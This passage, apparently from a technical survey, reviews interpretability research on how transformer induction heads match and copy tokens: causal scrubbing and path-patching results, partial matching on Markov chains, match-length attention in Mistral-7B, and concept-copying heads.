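The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* describes a model in which setting a component's output to zero gives a misleading result. Dropout randomly switched components off during training, so the model learned to use a backup whenever this component output zero. An experimenter who zeroes the component triggers the backup, sees little change, and wrongly concludes that the component does nothing. Resampling gives the component a nonzero output that carries the wrong information, so the backup stays off and performance drops.

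### Which information the induction heads use

Redwood Research applied the method to the two induction heads in the second layer of a two-layer model with eight heads per layer. One head in the first layer was a previous-token head. The team measured loss only after tokens for which a simple induction rule predicts better, on average, than statistics about which token usually comes next. Because they selected tokens rather than individual occurrences, the test included places where induction gives the wrong answer.

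The model's loss on this test was 0.160. When the team ran the two induction heads on a different text from the rest of the model, the loss rose to 0.213. The team's percentages show how much of this 0.053 difference a hypothesis recovers. The appendix to *Causal scrubbing* notes that such a percentage can exceed 100 or be negative, so it isn't a true fraction.

In the basic account of induction, the query comes from the embedding of the current token, the key from the previous-token head, and the value from the embedding of the token at the attended position. The team tested each of these claims separately, then all three together. Next they let more information through, and finally they tried to describe that information more specifically.

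| Information that reaches the induction heads | Query only | Key only | Value only | All together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic account | 51% | 79% | 90% | 35% |
| Adds the same tokens as read through all first-layer heads | 76% | 86% | 97% | 62% |
| Widens queries and keys to the last three tokens | 87% | 91% | 97% | 76% |
| Adds the actual attention of certain first-layer heads | 98% | 97% | 97% | 91% |
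| Replaces most of that attention with a simple description | 97% | 91% | 97% | 86% |
| Adds a rule for when the previous-token head behaves unusually | 97% | 94% | 97% | 89% |

The basic account recovered only 35 per cent, but this doesn't contradict Scherlis's 65, because the experiments tested different things. Scherlis's team required matching tokens to be identical. The scrubbing experiment only cut off some of the heads' inputs, so the heads kept their learned comparison and could still match "cat" with "cats". The 91 per cent further down the table therefore doesn't measure how much of the heads' behaviour exact matching explains.

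The largest single gain, from 35 to 62 per cent, comes from accounting for the many first-layer heads that attend partly to their own position, not from inexact matching. These heads add a transformed copy of the current token to the residual stream, and the induction heads evidently learned to read this copy as well as the original embedding. Elhage and colleagues had reported that the induction heads in their model read from just one first-layer head, but according to a later correction, a software bug introduced an error into the diagram behind this claim.

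The next step allowed for longer matches by widening the queries and keys to three tokens. For example, "Dursley" is split into the tokens "D", "urs" and "ley". When the model reaches "urs" for the second time, both "D" and "urs" match the earlier occurrence, which is stronger evidence for "ley" than "urs" alone. This step raised the total by 14 points, but longer matches may not account for all of that gain. The wider window also lets the key depend on the token that the head would copy, and the team suggested that the heads may perform induction only when copying certain tokens.

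The step to 91 per cent concerns first-layer heads that attend to earlier copies of the current token. At the last "Democratic" in one text, such a head attended to its own position and to every earlier "Democratic". Every copy has the same embedding, so the head's output is the same as if it had attended only to its own position. The team therefore treated three of these heads as if they always attended only to their own position. Doing this on the query side lowered the figure by only one point.

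One of the three heads attended from "GOP" to "Democratic" and "Party", which would mix information about those words into the query for "GOP". The team guessed that this was related to softer forms of induction. The simple description removes this mixing, yet the query side still recovered 97 per cent, so the mixing seems to matter little for the average loss on these tokens. Approximate matches could still arise in the induction head's own comparison, which the experiment did not change.

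The last row accounts for exceptions to the previous-token head's usual behaviour. In "I've", the model's tokenizer splits a curly apostrophe into two tokens, and the head attends from "ve" past both to "I". It also behaves unusually after "a" and "an", and on full stops and "to". The team sorted positions into typical and atypical, then resampled the head's attention only from positions of the same type. This added three points. Scherlis found that perfectly regular attention recovered 99 per cent. Both results can be true because his substitution always records the previous token, whereas resampling sometimes uses attention from a text where the head skipped a token, so the previous token is not recorded.

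### Measuring the change at every token

Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, ran a similar test with a stricter measure. Their model had the same design, with previous-token and induction heads in the same places. They measured the absolute change in loss at each of the first 300 tokens of 100,000 web texts and averaged the results.

Measuring absolute changes in loss prevents gains and losses from cancelling out. One text mentions the "Newport Folk Festival" and then the "Newport Jazz Festival". At the second "Newport", the intact model wrongly predicts "Folk" by induction. Taking information away from an induction head makes the model less confident in "Folk" and so lowers its loss on "Jazz". If we compare average losses, as the earlier experiment did, this improvement offsets damage elsewhere. With absolute changes, both count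 as behaviour that the hypothesis failed to explain.

On this measure, the basic account explained 28.2 per cent of the induction heads' effect. Adding the extra routes for the current and previous tokens raised this to 48.6 per cent, and extending the match to three tokens raised it to 55.2 per cent. In this experiment the longer window didn't let the key depend on the token to be copied, so the gain of 6.6 points is a cleaner estimate of what longer matches contribute. We can't subtract it from the earlier 14 points because the two experiments used different measures and sets of tokens.

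Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues made a much larger difference by letting the key in one of the two induction heads, head 1.5, depend on the token to be copied. This raised the share explained from 55.2 to 73.5 per cent. They had noticed that this head kept attending to names such as "Brazil" and "UFC" whatever the current token was, which they call parroting. The head seems to predict that a token that has appeared will appear again, more strongly for tokens that often repeated in training.

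Parroting doesn't compare the current token with anything, so it isn't a loose form of matching. An experimenter who fits an exact-match rule to a head that parrots and attributes the shortfall to similar tokens would overestimate approximate matching. Parroting may explain part of the quarter missing from Scherlis's test, though he didn't test for it.

Results on narrower sets of tokens support this account. Judging by the team's figures, before they added the parroting route their hypothesis explained about 76 per cent of the effect on tokens chosen because induction is useful there, but only about 46 per cent on repeats of less common tokens. The comparison is more reliable than the exact percentages, because the same figures imply 44 per cent for the full dataset, while the paper reports 55.2 elsewhere.

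Even the final version leaves more than a quarter of the effect unexplained. Like causal scrubbing, the method tests which inputs are sufficient to reproduce the behaviour, not whether two tokens must be identical for the head to match them.

Larger models can divide short and long matches between heads. GPT-2 small has two induction heads in its sixth layer. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features people can try to interpret, and examined the ten features most strongly associated with each head. One head's features responded mainly when at least two preceding tokens matched, while the other head mostly handled shorter matches. The inspection was qualitative, but it suggests one reason a model would have several induction heads that look redundant.

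### Does induction work equally well for every token?

The lookup program treats all tokens alike, and another experiment tested whether trained induction heads do too, using a two-layer attention-only model from the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda. It was motivated by a puzzle about how the model could fit in the required information when its residual stream has 256 coordinates and each head has 32. To predict B after "A B … A" for any two tokens, the model must store a record of A as well as B itself at B's position. An induction head must then carry B through only 32 numbers, accurately enough for the model to identify it in a vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens.

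The experimenter considered two ways this could work. In the first, the model stores B and a compressed copy of A in separate parts of the residual stream. The copy of A can be rough, since it is only used for matching, but the copy of B has to be accurate. In the second, the first layer subtracts A, so the position holds B − A. The induction head uses B − A both to find the match and as the content to copy. The final position already holds A, so adding B − A gives B. This saves space, but the subtracted copy of A also has to be accurate, or it won't cancel the A at the final position.

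To test these ideas, the experimenter generated random sequences of the form "… A B … A", with ten random tokens in each gap, and compared them with shuffled versions. Shuffling moved every token except the final A, so B was still in the text but almost never came right after A. Induction strength is the difference in the log odds of B:

```
strength = log(p / (1 − p)) − log(q / (1 − q))

p = probability of B after the original sequence
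q = probability of B after the shuffled sequence
```

For example, if the pair raises the probability of B from 0.1 per cent to 10 per cent, the strength is about 4.7. Since B appears in both versions, a head that only copies earlier tokens raises p and q by similar amounts, and most of that effect cancels.

The experimenter measured 10,000 tokens, each in 256 sequences as A and 256 as B. Induction strength was fairly high for almost all of them, so the model hadn't saved space by handling only a small subset. But the strength varied a lot between tokens. Some variation is unavoidable, because a head with 32 coordinates can treat at most 33 tokens exactly alike. The experiment doesn't show how much of the variation comes from this limit and how much from training, which may have covered some tokens more than others.

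The variation was about as wide for A as for B. This counts against the first hypothesis, which requires a much more accurate copy of B than of A and so predicts more variation for B. The second hypothesis requires accurate copies of both tokens, so it fits this result better.

Another test checked whether, when the text contains "A B", the model also raises the probability of B's neighbours, meaning tokens that don't appear in the sequence but whose output vectors resemble B's. Over 4,096 sequences, the neighbours' induction strength was about halfway between B's and that of random tokens. It dropped sharply from B to its nearest neighbour, then only slightly from there to the fifteenth nearest. The experimenter thought neither hypothesis explained the sharp drop, and suggested that B's presence in the text might matter in some additional way.

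The drop may reflect how vectors spread out in many dimensions. An output that points towards B also raises the scores of other tokens in proportion to how closely their vectors align with B's. If we draw 50,000 random directions in 32 dimensions, a typical one has a cosine of 1 with itself, about 0.65 with its nearest neighbour and about 0.57 with its fifteenth nearest, which is also a large drop followed by a small one. Lossy copying could therefore produce the pattern without any further mechanism, which weakens the case against the second hypothesis. The calculation doesn't establish the cause, because the model's vectors are not random and the experiment chose neighbours using all 256 coordinates.

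This leak happens when the head copies B. The final A was always identical to the earlier one, so the experiment did not measure how well the head matches a token that only resembles A. Testing that would require sequences that end in a near neighbour of A, with the same shuffled control.

### Wrong combinations of correct matches

A head can also make errors when every token it matches is the right one. One-layer models, for example, make "keep … in bay" errors because their QK and OV circuits are separate. Elhage and colleagues call a pattern such as "keep … in mind" a skip-trigram because it links three tokens with a gap after the first.

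This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the consequence. Suppose the head gives "keep" an attention weight of 0.8 when the current word is "in" and 0.6 when it is "at". Suppose also that attending fully to "keep" adds 5 to the output score of "mind" and 4 to that of "bay".

| Current word | Added to "mind" | Added to "bay" |
|---|---|---|
| in | 0.8 × 5 = 4.0 | 0.8 × 4 = 3.2 |
| at | 0.6 × 5 = 3.0 | 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 |

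After "at", the head wrongly favours "mind" over "bay". Changing the weights can't fix this, because the ratio between the two words is 5 to 4 in both rows.

Other parts of the model can partly correct the error. The direct path from the current token to the output could make "bay" more likely after "at", but it would do so in every text, including those without "keep". A second head could handle "at" separately, but that would leave the model one fewer head for other work. Elhage and colleagues think that splitting such patterns between the two circuits is probably worthwhile overall. They didn't measure how much the errors add to the loss or determine whether larger models make them too.

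Induction heads largely avoid this kind of error because they can read the pairing from the text and don't have to store it in their weights.

Even a complete list of skip-trigrams would not fully describe a one-layer model, because the attention weights must sum to one. Suppose a text consists of A or B, then C or D, then Q. The next letter is T after "A C Q" and "B D Q", and F after "A D Q" and "B C Q". No single earlier letter makes T or F more likely, so adding up each letter's separate contribution can't give the answer.

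Two heads in one layer can solve the task. The first attends to B whenever B is present and writes nothing. If B is absent, it attends to C and writes T, or attends to D and writes F. The second head does the same with A in place of B, and with T and F swapped. In the first head's weights, the link from C to T looks like an entry in a lookup table, but it takes effect only when B is absent.

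## Partial matches of longer contexts in models trained on Markov chains

An induction head can compare more than one recent token with the earlier text. Olsson and colleagues define induction heads to include those that match on the "current and/or recent tokens". In Scherlis's test, two-token matches accounted for part of one head's effect.

In experiments on artificial sequences, transformers learn to use partial matches when these carry information about the next token. If partial matches carry no such information and the model has another way to cope with scarce data, it learns to rely on exact matches. In language models, attention also rises with the number of matching tokens, but some heads attend to passages that token-by-token matching would miss.

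### Why exact matches run out

A Markov chain of order k is a random sequence in which the probabilities for the next token depend only on the last k tokens. In an order-2 chain over the letters A to E, for example, C might follow the pair "A B" 70 per cent of the time and D 30 per cent. If every sequence has its own probabilities, a model cannot memorise them in training and has to work them out from the sequence itself.

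The obvious method is to find every earlier occurrence of the last k tokens and count what came next. This is the exact lookup, but with all the matches instead of just the latest. Matches become scarce as k grows. An alphabet of five letters has 25 possible pairs, so in a sequence of 64 letters a given pair has occurred about 2.5 times on average, which is very little evidence about five possible continuations. There are 3,125 possible five-letter contexts, and most of them will not have occurred at all. GPT-2's vocabulary allows about 2.5 billion pairs, though real text repeats the common ones far more often than chance would.

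Counting also gives zero probability to any continuation that has not yet followed the current context, so the log loss is infinite if that continuation then appears.

### A circuit that scores each agreement separately

D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026), in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams*, prove that a two-layer transformer can avoid both problems by giving some weight to partial matches. They write out the model's weights by hand for a simplified attention-only design in which every token is a one-hot vector and each head's output has its own coordinates in the residual stream.

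Suppose an order-2 Markov chain generates the sequence, the current context is "A B", and an earlier stretch reads "D B C". The first layer has two heads that attend only by position, one to the previous token and the other to the token before that. At the position of C, they record that B was one step back and D two steps back.

The single head in the second layer then compares these records with the current context. The latest token, B, matches the record one step back, so the head adds β₁ to the score. The token before it, A, differs from the recorded D, so the head adds nothing for the older position. If they had matched, it would have added β₂. The head takes its value from the token C itself, so this position's attention weight goes to C as a probability.

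D'Angelo and colleagues use the term "match mask" for the set of positions where the tokens agree. An order-2 chain has four possible masks: both tokens agree, only the latest does, only the older one does, or neither does. A context of k tokens has 2ᵏ possible masks, and the first layer needs k copying heads.

```
score of position s    = sum of β_r over the context positions r that agree
weight of position s   = exp(score of s) / (sum of exp(score) over all positions)
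probability of token m = sum of the weights of the positions that hold m
```

Matching tokens don't have to be contiguous. For example, "A D" partially matches "A B" because the older token is the same, even though the latest one differs.

### One exact match against four partial ones

Suppose the current context has occurred once before, followed by X. Four other contexts match it on one token, and each is followed by Y. Twenty more match it on neither token and are followed by other letters. If β₁ and β₂ both equal β, the exact match contributes e²ᵝ to the softmax total, each partial match contributes eᵝ, and each of the other twenty contributes 1.

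| β | X | Y | Other letters together | Y if the exact match is missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.80 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.19 | 0.28 | 0.52 | 0.35 |
| 3 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.04 | 0.80 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

At β = 0, the head's prediction is the overall frequency of each letter, regardless of context. At β = 1, the four partial matches together outweigh the exact one, as they do for any β below ln 4 (about 1.39). At β = 3, the exact match has most of the weight, but Y still has a probability of one sixth.

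At β = 10, the head counts practically only exact matches when there are any. When there are none, all the weight goes to Y (last column), just as a sharper softmax gave nearly all the weight to "cats" when "cat" was missing.

### Smoothing methods for n-gram models

Language modellers faced the same shortage of exact matches decades ago, when they predicted words by counting n-grams, or runs of n consecutive words. Their remedies are called smoothing. Jelinek-Mercer smoothing predicts the next word from a weighted mixture of the counts for the full context, the counts for shorter contexts that end in the same words, and the overall word frequencies. The modeller fixes the weights in advance or tunes them on separate data.

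D'Angelo and colleagues show that their circuit computes a mixture of the same kind. Each component counts every position that agrees on at least a given set of tokens, so an exact match also counts towards the components for shorter contexts. In the example with β = 3, the mixture weights are 0.72 for two-token agreement, 0.23 for single-token agreement, and 0.05 for the plain letter frequencies.

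Unlike Jelinek-Mercer weights, these weights depend on the sequence. If the sequence contains no exact match, the two-token component drops out, and the shares of the other two become 0.76 and 0.24 without any change to β. Jelinek-Mercer smoothing also shortens "black cat" only to "cat", whereas the circuit gives weight to partial matches such as "black dog" as well.

Another classical method, Katz back-off, uses only the longest context that has occurred at least once. The circuit approaches this rule as β grows (last column of the table), but it still accepts non-contiguous matches.

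A simpler remedy adds a constant, called a pseudo-count, to every count. With a pseudo-count of 1 and five letters, a single exact match followed by X gives X a probability of (1 + 1)/(1 + 5), or one third, and each other letter one sixth. Exact counting would give X a probability of 1 from that one match.

The circuit can do this with a start token. D'Angelo and colleagues give the start token a value that spreads probability evenly over the vocabulary, and a score that doesn't depend on the current context. For a pseudo-count of 1 and five letters, that score is about 1.6 higher than an exact match's. The start token then gets five sixths of the attention weight when there is one exact match and a third when there are ten. When there are no exact matches and β is large, it gets nearly all the weight, and the output is a flat distribution. The start token therefore supplies a default prediction,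 unlike the attention sinks described earlier, which write almost nothing.

### What trained transformers learn

To find out whether training produces this circuit, D'Angelo and colleagues generated order-2 chains over five tokens in two ways. In the independent version, they drew the next-token probabilities for each of the 25 token pairs separately, so knowing what follows "D B" doesn't help predict what follows "A B". In the hierarchical version, all pairs that end in B share a parent distribution, and the probabilities for "A B" vary around it. The parent distributions vary around one overall distribution. At both levels, the shared distribution has the same weight as five observations.

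The experiment compared three kinds of model: the hand-built circuit, with only β left to set or train; the same simplified design with all its weights trained; and an ordinary two-layer transformer with learned embeddings, 64-coordinate vectors and an MLP. Training ran for a million steps, and the loss counted only the prediction after the final token. The error measure was the KL divergence between the model's prediction and the true probabilities.

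On independent chains without a start token, the hand-built circuit with β = 100 performed like exact counting and did badly on short sequences. D'Angelo and colleagues also derived an approximate formula that lowers β when data are scarce. For this task, it gives a β of about 1.6 for sequences of 32 tokens, 2.0 for 64 and 4.4 for 1,024. With these values, the circuit performed close to the best possible predictor, and the trained transformers learned much the same solution.

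Partial matches help here even though what follows "D B" doesn't help predict what follows "A B". Taken together, the tokens that follow the partial matches are spread over the whole vocabulary, so they act roughly like a constant added to every count, which is the right correction for independent chains.

With a start token available, the model no longer needed this substitute. The hand-built circuit did nearly as well as the best predictor even at large β. The trained models attended to the exact matches and the start token, but not to the partial matches.

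On hierarchical chains, the trained models still gave weight to partial matches even when they had a start token. All three kinds of model performed about equally well and clearly beat every version of counting with a fixed pseudo-count. The hand-built circuit did this with only two trained numbers, β₁ and β₂. The comparison covered only pseudo-count baselines, so it doesn't show whether the circuit would beat Jelinek-Mercer smoothing or Katz back-off on these sequences.

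This contrast is good evidence that partial matching can come from the task. The models had ample room to represent five tokens, and they learned near-exact matching when partial matches added no useful information. The evidence about how easily training finds the circuit is weaker, because in the simplified model without a start token, D'Angelo and colleagues initialized the first layer as copying heads. However, the ordinary transformer also learned the two-stage circuit on hierarchical chains.

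The experiment also isolates partial matching from approximate matching. Nothing in these chains makes B more like C than like D, because relabelling the tokens leaves the task unchanged. D'Angelo and colleagues prove that, in their simplified design, an idealised form of gradient descent preserves this symmetry if the initial weights have it. Once the first layer copies tokens by position, each comparison in the second layer can only test whether two tokens are equal. Partial matches come entirely from adding up the results of several such tests. Words are not interchangeable, so the proof gives no reason to expect pure equality tests in a language model.

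### When a partial match is good evidence

The best prediction from the same counts can depend on the kind of chain. In the earlier example, which uses a five-letter alphabet, one exact match is followed by X and four partial matches are followed by Y. Suppose each partial match comes from a different pair, and all four pairs end in the same letter as the current context. Bayes' rule then gives the best prediction for each kind of chain. For simplicity, the hierarchical calculation assumes that the overall distribution is known to be flat.

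| Kind of chain | X | Y | Each other letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Hierarchical | 0.33 | 0.42 | 0.08 |

In the hierarchical chain, Y should be more probable than X even though Y has never followed the current context. In the independent chain, Y should be no more probable than the letters that have not appeared, so a head would be wrong to rank it first. An equal β of 1 ranks Y first in both cases. An equal β of 3 gives X a probability of 0.80, which is far too high in both.

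Setting β₁ to about 2.12 and β₂ to about 1.16 reproduces the hierarchical answer exactly for these counts. The latest token gets the larger value, as it did in the models D'Angelo and colleagues trained. This ordering makes sense because pairs that end in the same letter share a parent distribution, while pairs that only begin with the same letter usually don't. D'Angelo and colleagues present this as an interpretation and leave open which values of β are optimal.

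Partial matches in ordinary text can be helpful or misleading. If "white cat" was followed by "purred", that is some evidence about what follows "black cat". If a ledger contains "invoice 4417: £90", the entry is a strong partial match for "invoice 4418:", but £90 is probably the wrong amount to copy. The correct amount depends on the one token that differs, so a head needs a large β for that position to get it right. A single head has to use the same learned comparison for both texts, unless other parts of the model change its queries or keys.

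### Match length in Mistral-7B

Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured how attention depends on match length in Mistral-7B, an open language model with 1,024 attention heads. The text came from four novels, cut into 100 windows of 2,048 tokens. For each current token and each earlier position, Oskin counted how many consecutive tokens just before that position matched the most recent tokens, including the current one. For example, if the current text ends in "to the", the position right after an earlier "to the" has a match length of at least two.

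Oskin then calculated the lift, which is the attention on a position divided by the head's average attention at the same distance, leaving out attention sinks. A lift of 1 means the match makes no difference. The table gives the average lift over all heads, followed by the lift for seven of the 13 heads that Oskin calls shared reader heads. Knowing which earlier passage these 13 heads attended to was especially useful for forecasting the model's predictions.

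| Heads | One matching token | Two | Three or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,024, weighted by attention | 1.71 | 3.80 | 4.6 |
| Layer 18, head 0 | 20.7 | 176.3 | 147.0 |
| Layer 18, head 2 | 15.9 | 79.7 | 86.1 |
| Layer 20, head 6 | 7.0 | 52.3 | 66.7 |
| Layer 17, head 26 | 5.1 | 19.8 | 19.0 |
| Layer 22, head 29 | 3.2 | 7.8 | 8.9 |
| Layer 15, head 21 | 2.1 | 7.9 | 7.5 |
| Layer 20, head 23 | 1.9 | 4.3 | 3.9 |

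Of the 1,024 heads, 107 had a lift of at least 3 for a single matching token. In 101 of these, longer matches raised the lift by a factor of at least 1.5. The lift was flat in five and fell in one.

Oskin describes this as the same exponential weighting that D'Angelo and colleagues found. The figures support the claim that attention increases with match length better than the claim that it increases exponentially. With equal β at every position, each further matching token should multiply the attention by about the same factor, as long as the match doesn't take most of the weight. Averaged over all heads, the second matching token multiplies the lift by 2.2, but going from two tokens to three or more multiplies it by only 1.2. Several individual heads hardly change after two tokens, or decline slightly.

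β may be small for tokens further back, or these heads may mainly compare two tokens. Another possible reason is that attention weights can't exceed 1, so a head that already attends strongly to a two-token match can't add much weight when a third token matches. The study is also observational. In a novel, a passage that repeats three tokens probably resembles the current one in other ways too, and Oskin didn't edit the text or ablate any heads to separate these influences.

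Matching tokens also don't fully explain which passage the reader heads attend to. Oskin compared the heads with a simple rule that selects the earlier occurrence of the current token with the longest run of matching tokens before it. About half the time, the heads attended to the same occurrence that the rule selected. In roughly a tenth of the cases where the heads made a forecast, they were right and the rule was wrong. In about four fifths of the cases where only the heads were right, the passage they attended to shared no preceding token with the current text.

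In one such case, the current text was "to pay the", and the heads attended to an earlier "to tell the", followed by "coach", from the scene just before. The unbroken match before the answer is only one word, "the". Oskin thinks the heads pick passages from the same scene or about the same person, using information that a comparison of recent tokens misses. This fits the numbers, but the cases are all disagreements with the longest-match rule, which will tend to involve short matches. Oskin didn't measure how often a random earlier occurrence would share no preceding token.

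This problem affects the overall gain less. Oskin started with a forecaster based on word statistics and measured how much more often it agreed with Mistral's top prediction after adding a copying rule. Copying from the occurrence the reader heads attended to added about 1.6 percentage points. Four rules that chose an occurrence from the text alone, including the longest-match rule, added between 0.83 and 0.96 points. The heads' attention therefore contains useful information that these rules lack. The tests on novels covered only fairly short distances, and Oskin found that matching depended much more on the exact word over tens of thousands of tokens.

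*Interpretable Next-token Prediction via the Generalized Induction Head* (Kim, Mantena and colleagues, 2025) describes a module designed to retrieve similar sequences from earlier in the input. It combines exact n-gram matching with fuzzy matching, which uses a similarity measure computed by a neural network. Fuzzy matching can find a passage that exact matching would miss because of a typo or a change of wording. D'Angelo and colleagues' circuit counts only identical tokens as matches, so it would also miss such a passage if every word in the context had changed. Because Kim and colleagues' module was designed to match this way, it illustrates what a generalised induction head could do but is not evidence of what trained heads compute.

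### Several candidates for the same token

When a token has occurred many times, heads in the same layer can divide their attention among the candidates in different ways. In *Not all induction heads are created equal*, Saanum and Schulz (2025) gave Alibaba's open model Qwen2.5-1.5B a phrase from Shakespeare's *Richard III* repeated seven times and looked at induction heads in layer 15. Head 1 attended mostly to the latest repetition, as the lookup program does. Head 6 attended mostly to the first. Head 4 spread its attention about equally over all of them, and head 7 did much the same but also attended to neighbouring tokens.

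The phrase was identical each time, so token matching would not favour one repetition over another. The differences between heads 1, 4 and 6 presumably come from position. When Saanum and Schulz scrambled the words of the third repetition, heads 4 and 7 almost stopped attending to it. Every word was still there, but its neighbours had changed, so each position was at best a partial match.

They also made three scrambled versions of the phrase and repeated each one three times in random order. At first, head 7 attended to the successors of the current word in all versions alike. After the third phrase, it attended mainly to successors in the matching version. Saanum and Schulz suggest that an adaptive learning mechanism caused this change, perhaps one that uses prediction errors. But a fixed rule could produce a similar change. In D'Angelo and colleagues' circuit, partial matches share the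 weight until a fuller match appears in the text. The fuller match then receives most of the weight, although β stays the same.

Saanum, Demircan and colleagues (2025) ran a larger follow-up experiment in *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models*. They arranged eight random tokens in four different orders and repeated each order eight times in a shuffled sequence, so a token's successor depended on which order it was in. In three Qwen2.5 models, some induction heads in later layers, which the team calls adaptive heads, came to attend to the successor from the right order. Heads in earlier layers, which it calls static heads, continued to attend to the wrong successors as well.

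Matching two tokens is often enough for this task because, if the orders are random, a given pair of neighbours appears in at least one of the other three orders only about a third of the time. In a harder version, the shuffled groups formed larger repeating patterns. Predicting the first token of the next group then requires information from at least four tokens back. Some heads also predicted this token, so they were using more than the last two or three tokens.

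Setting the output of every induction head to zero reduced the two smaller models to chance performance and made the 3-billion-parameter model much worse. Removing the same number of other heads had little effect.

A narrower ablation gives a clue to how the adaptive heads work. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, head 4 in layer 13 attends to the previous token, and head 3 in layer 14 is an induction head. With the earlier head removed, the induction head still attended mostly to successors of the current token, but it almost lost the ability to pick the one from the right context. If the earlier head had supplied only the previous token's identity, removing it should have stopped the induction head from finding successors.

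In D'Angelo and colleagues' terms, this looks like losing β for the older tokens while keeping it for the latest one. Every position that follows an earlier occurrence of the current token would then get the same score, whatever came before that occurrence. Information about the latest token must reach the induction head by another route. Saanum and colleagues propose that previous-token heads in successive layers pass information forward one step at a time, so a head in layer 13 can carry information from well before the previous token. Setting a head's output to zero can itself disrupt the model, but a general disruption would probably have reduced attention to all successors, and that attention stayed mostly intact.

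The team also found adaptive heads in four models from other families or generations. They tested Qwen2.5-1.5B on ordinary sentences. One text mentions seeing the Alamo in San Antonio and the Golden Gate Bridge in San Francisco, then ends with "After seeing the Alamo, I realized how much I liked San". An adaptive head in layer 19 attended more to "Antonio" than to "Francisco", while a static head in layer 2 attended to both about equally. The pattern held on average over 16 such texts, each tested with the examples in both orders.

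Adding up token matches next to "San" can't explain this preference, because the word before the final "San" is "liked", and neither earlier "San" follows that word. The clue is "Alamo", which comes after "San Antonio" in the first sentence and several words before "San" in the second. The head's query or keys must contain information about what the passage refers to, from the prompt or from what the model learned about the two cities in training.

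## Heads that copy tokens and heads that copy word meanings

Attention heads can be inexact in what they copy as well as where they attend. Researchers have found that several open language models have some heads that copy the next token and others that copy something closer to the meaning of a whole word. Removing enough of the token-copying heads may cause a model to paraphrase a sentence it would otherwise repeat word for word.

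### The proposal of approximate induction

Olsson and colleagues describe induction as a nearest-neighbour search. The head completes the pattern `A* B* ... A` with B, where A* and B* are only similar to A and B, respectively. If a text contains the French sentence "le chat dort" and later, in English, "the cat", the head would match "cat" with "chat", attend to "dort", and raise the probability of "sleeps".

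This takes two separate approximations, and a head could do one without the other. Matching "cat" with "chat" is approximate matching, which depends on the QK circuit. Turning "dort" into "sleeps" is approximate copying, which depends on the OV circuit and perhaps on later layers.

As evidence, Olsson and colleagues presented three heads from a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. All three pass the usual test on repeated random tokens.

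| Head | Layer | Copying score | Prefix-matching score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Literal copying | 21 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Translation | 7 | 0.20 | 0.85 |
| Pattern matching | 8 (26 in the paper's text) | 0.69 | 0.94 |

Olsson and colleagues ran the translation head on a passage in English, French and German. At each word, the head attended to the word that came next in meaning in an earlier version of the passage, moving out of order where the languages differ in word order. It didn't always directly raise the probability of the correct translation. They guess that later layers have to process its output, which would fit its low copying score.

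The test of the pattern-matching head used lines generated from four templates, each line followed by a number that identified its template. After "January bird:", the head attended mainly to the label of "April fish", which has the same pattern, rather than the label of "grey bird", which shares a word. On similar problems, about 65 per cent of its attention went to correct positions, compared with about 25 per cent if it had spread its attention evenly over the earlier labels. The head then only has to copy a number, so this result is evidence for approximate matching but doesn't test approximate copying.

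Olsson and colleagues acknowledge that the evidence is weak, calling the examples anecdotal and rating the argument as establishing only "plausibility". They chose which heads to show. They also had no ablations for models of this size, so they couldn't tell whether the model needed these heads to translate.

They suggest two reasons why one head might copy both tokens and word meanings. It may always make the same general comparison, with literal copying as the special case where the text repeats exactly. Or it may copy literally when it reads token embeddings, and more abstractly when it reads the output of earlier layers, where "cat" and "chat" may have similar vectors. The three examples fit both explanations.

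### Matching words by category

Crosbie and Shutova (2024), in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, tested approximate matching with ablations in two open models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. Their prompts contained labelled word pairs, with "Foo" for a fruit followed by an animal and "Bar" for a piece of furniture followed by a profession. In the two-label version, they left out examples such as "mango monkey: Foo" when the question was "mango shark:", so the model couldn't find the answer by looking up "mango". A four-label version added two more kinds of pair.

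They ranked all heads by prefix-matching score and replaced the outputs of the top 3 per cent with average values. As a control, they did the same to randomly chosen heads in the same layers. In a third test, they left the top heads in place but blocked their attention to tokens that had followed a token of the same category. The table gives accuracy in per cent. Guessing would score 50 with two labels and 25 with four.

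| Model and task | Intact | Top heads removed | Attention blocked | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, two labels | 99.4 | 69.4 | 82.2 | 98.3 |
| Llama-3-8B, four labels | 78.3 | 40.8 | 45.2 | 71.4 |
| InternLM2-20B, two labels | 95.6 | 89.1 | 83.3 | 96.3 |
| InternLM2-20B, four labels | 77.3 | 41.3 | 37.4 | 73.1 |

Heads selected for repeating random tokens therefore matter for a task that exact repetition can't solve. It is less clear whether they do the category matching themselves. Another part of the model could classify a mango as a fruit, and the induction heads could then just copy the label.

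The blocking experiment doesn't settle this, because it also cut the links from each colon to the labels after earlier colons. Those links rely on exact matches, since the colons are identical tokens. A model whose heads can't attend to the labels will do badly no matter how it compares fruits.

The attention patterns are better evidence for approximate matching. Crosbie and Shutova looked at the five heads with the highest prefix-matching scores in Llama-3-8B. At "ape", the last token of "grape", the highest-scoring head attended to tokens that had followed other fruits. They saw similar patterns in several heads and samples but did not measure how common these patterns were.

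### Two copying scores

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied approximate copying, starting from words that tokenizers split into pieces. For example, "waxwing", the name of a bird, becomes "w", "ax" and "wing". A token induction head would copy these pieces one at a time. Feucht and colleagues proposed that models also have concept induction heads, which copy the whole word at once.

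The idea comes from a theory in psychology that people read both by sounding out letters and by recognising whole words. One patient with a brain injury read CANARY aloud as "parrot". He could apparently still reach the meaning of the word but not its letters.

To find both kinds of head, the team used activation patching, which copies a component's output from one run of the model into another. The concept-copying test has four steps:

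1. Write a clean prompt with a series of random tokens followed by "waxwing". After a line break, repeat the random tokens and add only "w".
2. Make a corrupted prompt by replacing everything before the line break with other random tokens, so there is no earlier "waxwing" to copy.
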